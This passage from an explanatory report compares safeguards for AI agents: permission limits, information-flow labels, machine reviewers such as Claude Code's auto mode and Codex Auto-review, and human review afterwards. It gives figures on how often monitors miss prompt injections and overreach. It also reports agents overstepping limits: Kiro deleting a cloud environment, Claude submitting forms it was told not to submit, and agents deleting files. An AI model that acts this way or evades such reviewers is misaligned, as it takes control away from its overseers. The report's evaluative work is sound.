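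Some advance rules look like enforced limits but depend on a model's judgement. Claude Code's automatic mode has "hard denies", a category of actions, such as sending code or secrets somewhere external, that its reviewing model is designed never to approve. Users who want such an action have to leave the mode or run the command themselves, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. The rule protects users from approving an action hastily, but the model can misjudge whether a command falls into the category. Replit's separated databases work without anyone having to make that judgement.

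### When the agent has a person's permissions

An enforced limit helps only if it is narrow enough. Amazon's programming agent Kiro was acting within its permissions when it took a cloud service offline in December 2025. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* summarises a Financial Times report in which unnamed employees described the incident. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions.

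Such changes normally need a second signature. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed it, while Techzine reports that the engineers didn't require one in this case.

Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blames misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. Amazon also says the outage affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, and prompted no customer inquiries. It has since required peer review for access to live systems.

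The two versions support much the same conclusion about where to put a check. The software enforced a permission that was too broad. An experienced engineer may need the right to delete an environment a few times a year and can generally be trusted not to use it to fix a small bug. An agent doesn't inherit that restraint along with the right. Its permissions therefore have to be based on the task, not on the rank of the person who assigns it.

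Writing a separate set of permissions for every task is tedious, and people take shortcuts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allow any command and another 43 percent whose rules allow everything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users decided in advance and without time pressure, but many of them chose broad rules to avoid being asked. Anthropic now ignores the broadest rules while its automatic mode is on.

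### Labels that follow the data

A permission to pay from an account covers both payments the user requested and payments triggered by a planted instruction. **Information-flow control** distinguishes the two by recording where data came from and using fixed rules, not a model's judgement, to determine what the agent may do with it. Kolluri and colleagues describe how this works for agents.

Every piece of data carries two labels. The first marks it as trusted, like the user's request, or untrusted, like a web page or an email from a stranger. The second records who may read it, which for the passport scan might be only the user.

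When a model combines data x and y into new data z, the new label is ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where ⊔ combines the restrictions of both labels. Trusted and untrusted data together make untrusted data, and a summary of two private documents may go only to people who may read both. The same rule applies to the agent's context, which is everything the model can see when it chooses an action. After the agent has read one hotel review, all its later choices count as untrusted, even those unrelated to the review. This is crude, but nobody can reliably tell which words influenced a language model.

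Before each action, the system compares the labels with two rules:

- The **trusted-action rule** lets an action run only if the agent chose it in a trusted context.
- The **permitted-flow rule** lets data leave only if every recipient may read it.

Consequential actions must satisfy the trusted-action rule. For actions that send data out, satisfying either rule can be enough. Harmless actions, such as scrolling, don't need to satisfy either. If an action doesn't meet its requirements, the system blocks it or asks the user.

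In the hotel booking, the agent's context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads the listings. The payment therefore fails the trusted-action rule, and the system asks the user before paying. It also asks before sending the message with the passport scan, because the recipient isn't among the people allowed to read the scan. These checks work even if the model follows the planted instruction, because they depend only on the labels, not the text. A filter that scans pages for suspicious wording can't offer this guarantee.

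But the real hotel's address would also fail, because the user couldn't have listed it as a permitted reader before anyone knew which hotel the agent would choose.

An agent that reads many web pages would soon be asking about everything. Fides, an earlier system by several of the same researchers, reduces the number of questions by keeping untrusted text out of the agent's sight. It puts the text into a named container, which the agent can pass from one tool to another without reading the contents. If the agent needs a date from an email, a second, isolated model looks it up and puts the answer into another container, so the agent's own context stays trusted. The agent opens a container only when it has to read the text itself to decide what to do next, and from then on its context is untrusted.

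### Approving a source instead of an action

Kolluri and colleagues built a new agent, Prudentia, on top of Fides. They told it the rules so that it could plan around them, and required it to write down its reasons before opening a container. It can also ask the user for an **endorsement**, a statement that a piece of external data may be trusted. The endorsement covers the actions based on that data.

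Suppose a colleague emails a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, the agent's context becomes untrusted, all ten actions fail the trusted-action rule, and the user has to answer ten questions. Endorsing the email first changes its label to trusted, so the user answers only one question and the agent can carry out all ten items.

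It isn't always worth asking the user for an endorsement. In one test run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Prudentia noted that it would only have to report what it read, so it opened the texts without an endorsement and finished the task without asking the user anything.

An endorsement comes after the work starts, because the agent has to find the email first, but before the agent acts on the email. The user judges the source as a whole, which gives them a better chance to think than ten separate interruptions would.

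### Counting the interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent relies on its user. Let v(τ) be the number of actions in a run τ that break a rule and therefore need a person's answer. The **human intervention load** adds these up over all the tasks that the agent completes successfully:

load = Σ v(τᵢ), for every completed task i

The second measure, written TCR@k, is the share of all n tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions each:

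TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

Suppose an agent completes one of four tasks without help, one after a single question and one after three questions, and fails the fourth. Its load is 4. TCR@0 is 25 percent, TCR@1 is 50 percent and TCR@3 is 75 percent.

The researchers measure load by counting interventions in runs without any attack, and they assume that the user always says yes. Every question is therefore a false alarm. The measure shows how much an agent contributes to approval fatigue, but not how well users answer its questions. An agent can also lower its load by failing, since failed tasks don't count.

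Kolluri and colleagues argue that older comparisons were unfair to information-flow control. Researchers had compared protected agents that could not ask questions with unprotected agents that, in effect, had a person approving everything. In those comparisons, the protected agents completed up to 30 percent fewer tasks.

### Results on two benchmarks

The researchers first tested four designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The simplest requires approval before every consequential action, as many current products do. The table gives averages over five runs for the oldest and newest of the four models they tried.

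| Design | Load, GPT-4o | Load, GPT-5 | Completed without questions, GPT-4o | Completed without questions, GPT-5 | Completed with unlimited questions, GPT-4o | Completed with unlimited questions, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 59.4 | 52.0 | 28.0% | 35.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| Labels and rules only | 39.4 | 40.4 | 38.4% | 43.4% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| Fides | 7.8 | 41.3 | 50.3% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 78.9% |
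| Prudentia | 23.8 | 7.3 | 42.5% | 72.7% | 61.4% | 80.0% |

Adding labels and rules to the simplest agent cut its questions by between a fifth and a third without affecting how many tasks it completed. With GPT-5, Prudentia asked about a seventh as many questions as the simplest design. It completed 72.7 percent of the tasks without asking anything, about as many as the approval-based agent completed when all its questions were answered.

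Prudentia needed fewer interventions than the alternatives with GPT-5 and two smaller reasoning models, but not with GPT-4o, although Kolluri and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent. With GPT-4o, Prudentia asked three times as many questions as Fides and completed fewer tasks unaided. Part of the gap in questions arises because Fides completed fewer tasks overall, so it had fewer tasks to count. Planning around a set of rules seems to require a fairly capable model, which is less of an obstacle now than it was with GPT-4o.

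The extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, the average task cost about 4 to 6 cents with Prudentia, compared with roughly 1 cent or less with labels and rules alone. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

The second benchmark, WASP, plants instructions in posts on simulated versions of Reddit and the programming site GitLab, while the agent tries to add a comment or upvote a post. In 84 test cases with each of four models, no attack diverted Prudentia, and it never had to ask the user anything. The same attacks diverted the simplest agent in 15 to 29 percent of cases on GitLab and 36 to 61 percent on Reddit. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks with every model, probably because the planted text never reached the part of the system that chose the actions.

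These conditions were favourable because an agent can upvote a post without reading it, so the untrusted text could stay in its container throughout. An agent that compares hotels, however, has to use what the listings contain. The isolated model can extract a price, but if the next step depends on the text, the agent must open it and go back to asking the user questions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

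Information-flow control guarantees only that untrusted data can't cause an action that breaks the rules. Endorsing data makes it trusted, so the guarantee then depends on the user's judgement of the source. If someone with access to the colleague's account added an eleventh item to the email with ten, asking for the company's invoices to be sent to an outside address, a user who endorsed the email would also be agreeing to that request. If each item needed separate approval, the user would at least see the strange request on its own, though perhaps after clicking "yes" ten times.

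Khodayari and colleagues found that most instructions planted in web pages are invisible in a browser, so a user who endorses a page after reading it on screen may be endorsing text that only the agent has read. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these questions to later work. They suggest showing the user the labels and the origin of the data, and warn that attackers may try to manipulate what is shown. Their experiments involved no human participants, so we don't know how often people would endorse a poisoned source.

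Someone also has to assign the labels correctly. For WASP, the researchers marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and everything the website itself provided, including its buttons, as trusted. That makes sense for two familiar sites whose owners aren't the attackers. On a shopping site, the same rule would label a pre-ticked insurance box as trusted, because the shop put it there. It might also have let Operator buy the eggs, since the prices and the order button came from the shop. Treating the whole page as untrusted would catch both problems, but the agent would have to ask before nearly every purchase.

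The rules also allow mistakes that involve no outside influence. An agent might misread "cancel my job" and delete the wrong one. The request came from the user, so if the list of jobs also counts as trusted, the deletion satisfies the rules. Kolluri and colleagues accept this. They think information-flow control can replace a person's approval as a defence against attacks, but not against a model's errors. An agent with an intervention load of zero asked no security questions, but it may still have done the wrong thing.

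The rules also don't cover what the agent tells its user. In the password example, the mailbox contained a second, similar message from an AOL address. The agent could have passed the fraudulent link in that message to the user without asking first, because reporting information isn't a consequential action. The user would then have taken the consequential action by clicking the link.

Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for private data. The researchers considered letting users approve a document in advance for release to any recipient, but decided against it. They argue that whether it is right to share something private depends so much on the situation that a person should approve each disclosure separately. The hotel guest would therefore still have to check the recipient of the passport scan just before the agent sends the message.

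## The case for a machine reviewer that calls a person for exceptions

Information-flow control may let an agent delete the wrong job, because its labels don't record what the user meant. A machine reviewer can compare the deletion with the request. The user could also do this, often better, but may not read the next question after answering fifty. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company's machine reviewer stopped many more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Supporters want a model to judge the agent's actions and leave people only the few cases it can't settle.

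*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate reviewer for its programming agent, Codex. The working agent is built to finish the task, so it may treat an approval rule as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a proposed action should run, and developers can test and improve it separately.

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a working example with published error rates. The company introduced it as a preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

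### How auto mode handles an action

In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

In auto mode, a program called a probe scans files, web pages and the results of the agent's actions, such as the list of branches, before the agent reads them. If any text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning but leaves the text in place.

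When the agent proposes an action, software first applies fixed rules. Users can write rules that allow or forbid particular commands, or that always require the user's approval. Read-only actions and edits to most files in the project folder run without review. Anthropic exempts the edits because programmers can inspect them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, go to the reviewer.

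The reviewer's fast filter outputs only yes or no, and most actions pass it and run. When the filter flags an action, the slower stage reads the same material but reasons about it before deciding. It would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the command was irreversible.

A block doesn't normally interrupt the user. The agent receives an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block, though it can also ask the user for permission. The user sees a notification and can retry the action from a list of recent refusals. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval.

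In some runs, no person is available to consult. At launch, auto mode ended these runs when they reached the limit. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a looser arrangement, in which the agent keeps working but the blocked action still doesn't run.

Claude Code can also delegate parts of a task to other agents. These agents get their instructions from the main agent, so a reviewer that looked only at their work could mistake an unauthorised task for one the user requested. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before an agent starts and reviews all of that agent's actions when it finishes.

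### What counts as permission

It is often easier to recognise that a command deletes something than to decide whether the user authorised the deletion. Anthropic tells the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. A force-push overwrites a project's shared history, and under Anthropic's configuration guide, "force-push this branch" authorises one but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

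In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that a force-push or deletion was dangerous but mistook something in the conversation for permission, such as a request to clean up a proposed change or the user's approval of a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt. The reviewer is therefore weakest at judging whether the user has given permission, a question the user can often answer immediately.

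Users can reduce the ambiguity by stating limits. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks code uploads until the user withdraws the instruction. But the reviewer finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, so the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

### What the reviewer doesn't see

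Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent sends to other software. The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer because an agent that has misjudged a situation can write a persuasive account of why a deletion is safe. It also withholds the results of the agent's actions because they can contain planted instructions. Google keeps a page's text from Chrome's reviewer for the same reason. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send a project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to follow it. The reviewer never sees the file, but it can block the action because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

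Anthropic tested two alternatives. Adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the request, perhaps because the agent's account influenced its judgement. When shown only the tool calls, the reviewer had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The chosen design can't trace where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent took that name from the list of jobs or made it up. A later rule partly addresses this. When the agent tries to delete a folder whose name appears only in an earlier command's output, the reviewer blocks the deletion until the user names the folder or the agent writes its name into the command.

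In the hotel booking, a reviewer with this design would receive the user's request to send the hotel the passport details, followed by a message to an unfamiliar address. Without the listing or the booking receipt, it could not reliably tell the hotel's real address from the planted one. It could allow both, or block both and leave the user to decide.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different design for Codex, in which the reviewer receives relevant tool results and the agent's visible progress updates, but not its private reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing information without changing anything. A reviewer like this could find that the passport's destination came from a hotel listing, but it would also read whatever an attacker had planted there.

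### Error rates and rare harm

Besides the error rates on real actions, Anthropic's March 2026 figures for auto mode include a test on invented attempts to leak data.

| Reviewer | False alarm rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

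OpenAI defends letting a separate code-review tool miss some more problems in order to reduce false alarms. It argues that people will bypass a slow or noisy check even if it is technically sound.

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. At the full system's error rates, auto mode would catch about 8 of those 10 and raise about 40 false alarms, so roughly one block in six would stop a harmful action. The filter alone would catch about 9 but raise some 850 false alarms, so only about one block in 90 would stop a harmful action.

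If one action in a thousand is harmful, the slower stage avoids about 800 false alarms for each additional harmful action it lets through. The true rate may be higher or lower, and the trade-off looks better the rarer harmful actions are.

The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic found these cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

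Few of the 40 false alarms would lead to a question for the user. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the limit of 20 blocks through false alarms alone. Some sessions will reach it much sooner, because false alarms tend to cluster when the reviewer lacks information about which servers and services a company trusts.

Auto mode wouldn't ask a person about the two missed actions, because it calls one when the agent is repeatedly blocked, not whenever the reviewer might be wrong. A reviewer that mistakes an old approval for consent allows the action without asking anyone.

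### How Codex divides the work

Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. The separate reviewer considers only requests to go outside it and certain other actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as visiting a new website.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the division with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. The proportions depend on how each organisation sets its boundary. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox before loosening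 the reviewer.

In another test, Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. The other 0.9 percent may not all be false alarms, because some users may have approved requests by habit.

Auto-review missed 9.7 percent of invented overreaching actions but only 0.7 percent of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering in the count raised the miss rate for injections to 9.8 percent. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly let these cases through because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

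These figures can't show whether OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's. The 9.7 percent comes from invented cases and the 17 percent from real ones, and the two companies give their reviewers different actions to judge.

OpenAI also limits what a person can override. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the action again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews, Codex ends its current turn.

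Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. The reviewer also can't catch harm that stays inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its purpose could write a request that looks innocent.

### What the later tests add

Anthropic ran or commissioned several more tests before making auto mode the default in August 2026. As the seller, it had an interest in the results, though it also published some limitations.

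Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the reviewer with attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

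The improved reviewer caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Its miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks together fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic didn't just patch the examples it received. But the company didn't report a separate miss rate for the unseen attacks or say whether false alarms increased. It also warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

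Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the problem of when a reviewer should intervene, which better detection alone won't solve. The reviewer can step in when an agent writes a risky change or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Stepping in early blocks work that might never have caused harm, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent even with permission checks off. If that average covers the same three models and each faced 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. A drop from two to none could easily be chance, so most of the resistance comes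 from the models themselves.

A reviewer could make a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts when Codex had full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. Full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the sandbox may explain part of the drop. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection instead of either company's, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

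Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is closer to everyday use. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent.

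Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and anyone who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work in manual mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's rate would look lower even if it prevented no more harm.

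### Outside evidence and Willison's objections

Independent tests are scarce. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one from April 2026, before Anthropic made the changes described above. The researchers wrote 128 requests for software maintenance tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. They judged each of the 253 resulting actions that changed something.

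Auto mode missed 81 percent of the harmful actions. In 93 of the 253 cases, the agent edited files inside the project, which the reviewer doesn't examine. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the reviewer still missed 70.3 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, and attribute the difference to their deliberately ambiguous tasks. Their figures therefore don't measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. They do support Anthropic's finding that the reviewer has trouble judging how far the user's permission extends. They also show that agents can often get the same result by editing a file as by running a command. A programmer may be able to reverse that edit with version control, but only after someone notices it.

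When auto mode launched, Simon Willison (2026), who blogs about AI tools, objected that a defence based on a model can give different answers to similar cases. He preferred a sandbox that predictably restricts files and network connections. He also noted that auto mode lets the agent install software packages already listed in a project's files, so it wouldn't protect users if someone had tampered with one of them.

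By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He still objected that it had missed 11 percent of dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it resisted prompt injection. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

His objection is strongest for deliberate attacks. An average miss rate is a reasonable guide to accidents if the test cases resemble everyday mistakes, but an attacker can keep searching for a case that the reviewer misses and use it repeatedly. Later in August, Willison described the work of an outside researcher who reported getting harmful code past auto mode in about 80 percent of attempts. Auto mode sometimes blocked the agent's efforts to stop the code, according to the report.

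Accidents are another reason to keep the sandbox. Willison quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files and found that this most often happened when Codex was running with full access and neither a sandbox nor Auto-review. Either protection might have prevented the deletions, but it's unclear from the reports which would have mattered more.

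Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also says that a model-based defence isn't enough on its own. A reviewer that relies on the user's intentions is especially weak when someone tricks the user into giving the harmful instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, before auto mode launched, Claude carried out such an instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic later added hard denies to auto mode, including one on sending secrets outside, and these address some of these cases.

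### Where a person still has to look

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. Anthropic meant it for the first group, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. Now that it is the default, careful reviewers also get it unless they choose another mode. Anthropic justifies the change by comparing auto mode with the typical user, who approves nearly everything.

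Anthropic wants people to review high-stakes changes themselves. For these, Claude Code users can require manual approval before certain commands, such as uploading code, even in auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how engineers at Nuro, a company developing self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands and let the machine reviewer judge the rest. One of them switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews code for him, so that he can read each review before it goes out.

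On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The figures Anthropic had published came from Claude Code, where programmers can often restore a changed file, so they don't show how well the reviewer judges a message to a stranger.

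Anthropic's guide to its Chrome extension advises users to watch closely, or return to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. The guide also prohibits Claude from making purchases or handling sensitive identity data, so the extension should refuse to pay for the hotel room or send the passport scan.

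## The case for reviewing and undoing afterwards

Approval requests, advance limits and machine reviewers are all meant to stop bad actions before they run, but each lets some through. Supporters of reviewing afterwards would let the agent finish, then have a person check the result and reverse whatever is wrong.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards spares the user interruptions. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people try the Microsoft prototype Magentic-UI, eight wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review its work. Users can also spot mistakes in a finished result that no single step reveals. If an agent books a hotel for the 14th and a train for the 15th, each request looks fine on its own. People sometimes learn what they want only by seeing the options. Five of the 12 participants added dishes to a food order after the agent brought up the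 menu.

These advantages count for little unless the person notices the mistake and can still reverse it.

### Before release and after the effect

A person can review an agent's finished work before or after it takes effect. In a review beforehand, the agent has prepared everything except the last step, and the user checks an email draft, a filled shopping cart or a proposed code change. Rejecting the work wastes only the agent's effort, because nothing has been sent, bought or merged yet. In a review afterwards, the agent has already placed the order or sent the message, and the reviewer checks whether it caused any harm.

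Wang and colleagues point out that if the agent could only report, it would have answered the request for eggs with a list of prices instead of a purchase. An agent that could fill a cart but not check out would have been nearly as safe.

In the hotel booking, a user who reviews the agent's prepared actions before releasing them would see the price, dates, recipient and attachment together, and would have time to look up the hotel's real email address. But the agent can't prepare the whole task in advance, because the hotel sends its receipt only after the payment. Any step that depends on the receipt has to wait until the user releases the payment. A long task may need several releases, each much like an approval request.

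The agent also has to stop where it is supposed to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* covers two of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

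An email account that lets the agent save drafts but not send them would work even if the agent didn't recognise the last step.

Even when nothing can be released without review, the reviewer still has to find the error. Wang and colleagues' collection includes a report that Deloitte produced, partly with an AI model, for an Australian government department at a price of 440,000 Australian dollars. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm noticed these errors after publication.

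### Reading the trace of a finished task

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find an agent's errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. They could edit the plans, watch the browser, take over and read the trace afterwards. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

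In six of these attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants caught that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

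The other two tasks went better. People working with the agent got one of nine pizza orders and five of ten recipe lists wrong. In the failed pizza order, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A reviewer who relies on the agent's record can repeat the agent's mistake, so it is safer to check the cart itself.

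Participants also found the trace long and repetitive. The researchers therefore tried three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes a task compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary was tested on different tasks, though, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

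For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement to the matching part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used the original display for four answers and the new one for the other four.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
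| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more wrong answers with the new display than with the original, according to counts derived from the paper's averages. Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the original display. The time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is barely statistically significant.

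The design of the checklist may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. Omissions were even harder to catch because a trace contains only what the agent did. Every participant felt on at least one task that the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough.

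These people knew they were looking for errors and could use a browser to redo the task. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. But the researchers chose questions that nobody could settle from a single screenshot, and many everyday results are easier to check.

### Work that passes its tests

Programmers have better tools for checking an agent's work than most people do, because they can run the code and see what happens. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 programmers used that advantage. Each did six short Python tasks with a programming agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

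One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The table shows how far their checking got.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
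|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the remaining two by other routes.

Almost all participants checked something, but in 23 tasks they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five others, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. Participants were usually confident even when they had missed something, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79 percent).

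Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 on the ones they missed. They spent some of the extra time repairing the code after finding the defect, so we can't conclude that five more minutes would have caught the rest.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed silent defects in 12 of 24 cases (50 percent) when the defect came immediately after a task that had failed its tests, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder than others, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they call it suggestive. If it holds up, people reviewing a reliable agent will seldom be on guard, because the agent rarely fails visibly.

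Showing people their mistakes may help more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

Neither study looked at people reviewing a purchase or a message. A wrong recipient is easier to understand than faulty refund logic, but a hotel guest can't test a booking by running it again with different inputs. In the programming study, the six beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Most people who delegate a booking or a tax form are closer in skill to the beginners.

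### Auditing thousands of sessions

A company whose agents complete thousands of sessions a day can't have people read every trace, but software can score each finished session and pass the suspicious ones to an analyst. This audit comes too late to prevent a harmful action, but the company can use it to limit further harm and identify which customers to warn.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested several such detectors on sessions where planted text had redirected the agent. They argue that most published tests are too easy. In the 11 they examined, attacks or other anomalies made up at least 16 percent of the test cases, while a real company would probably see a far smaller share. The table shows their results on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions, recalculated for a company where 2 percent of sessions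 are hijacked.

| What the detector examines | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as session length | 20.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and which tools the agent called | 22.9% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and the order of the calls | 31.8% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| The full text of the session | 23.7% | 0% | 15 | 100% |

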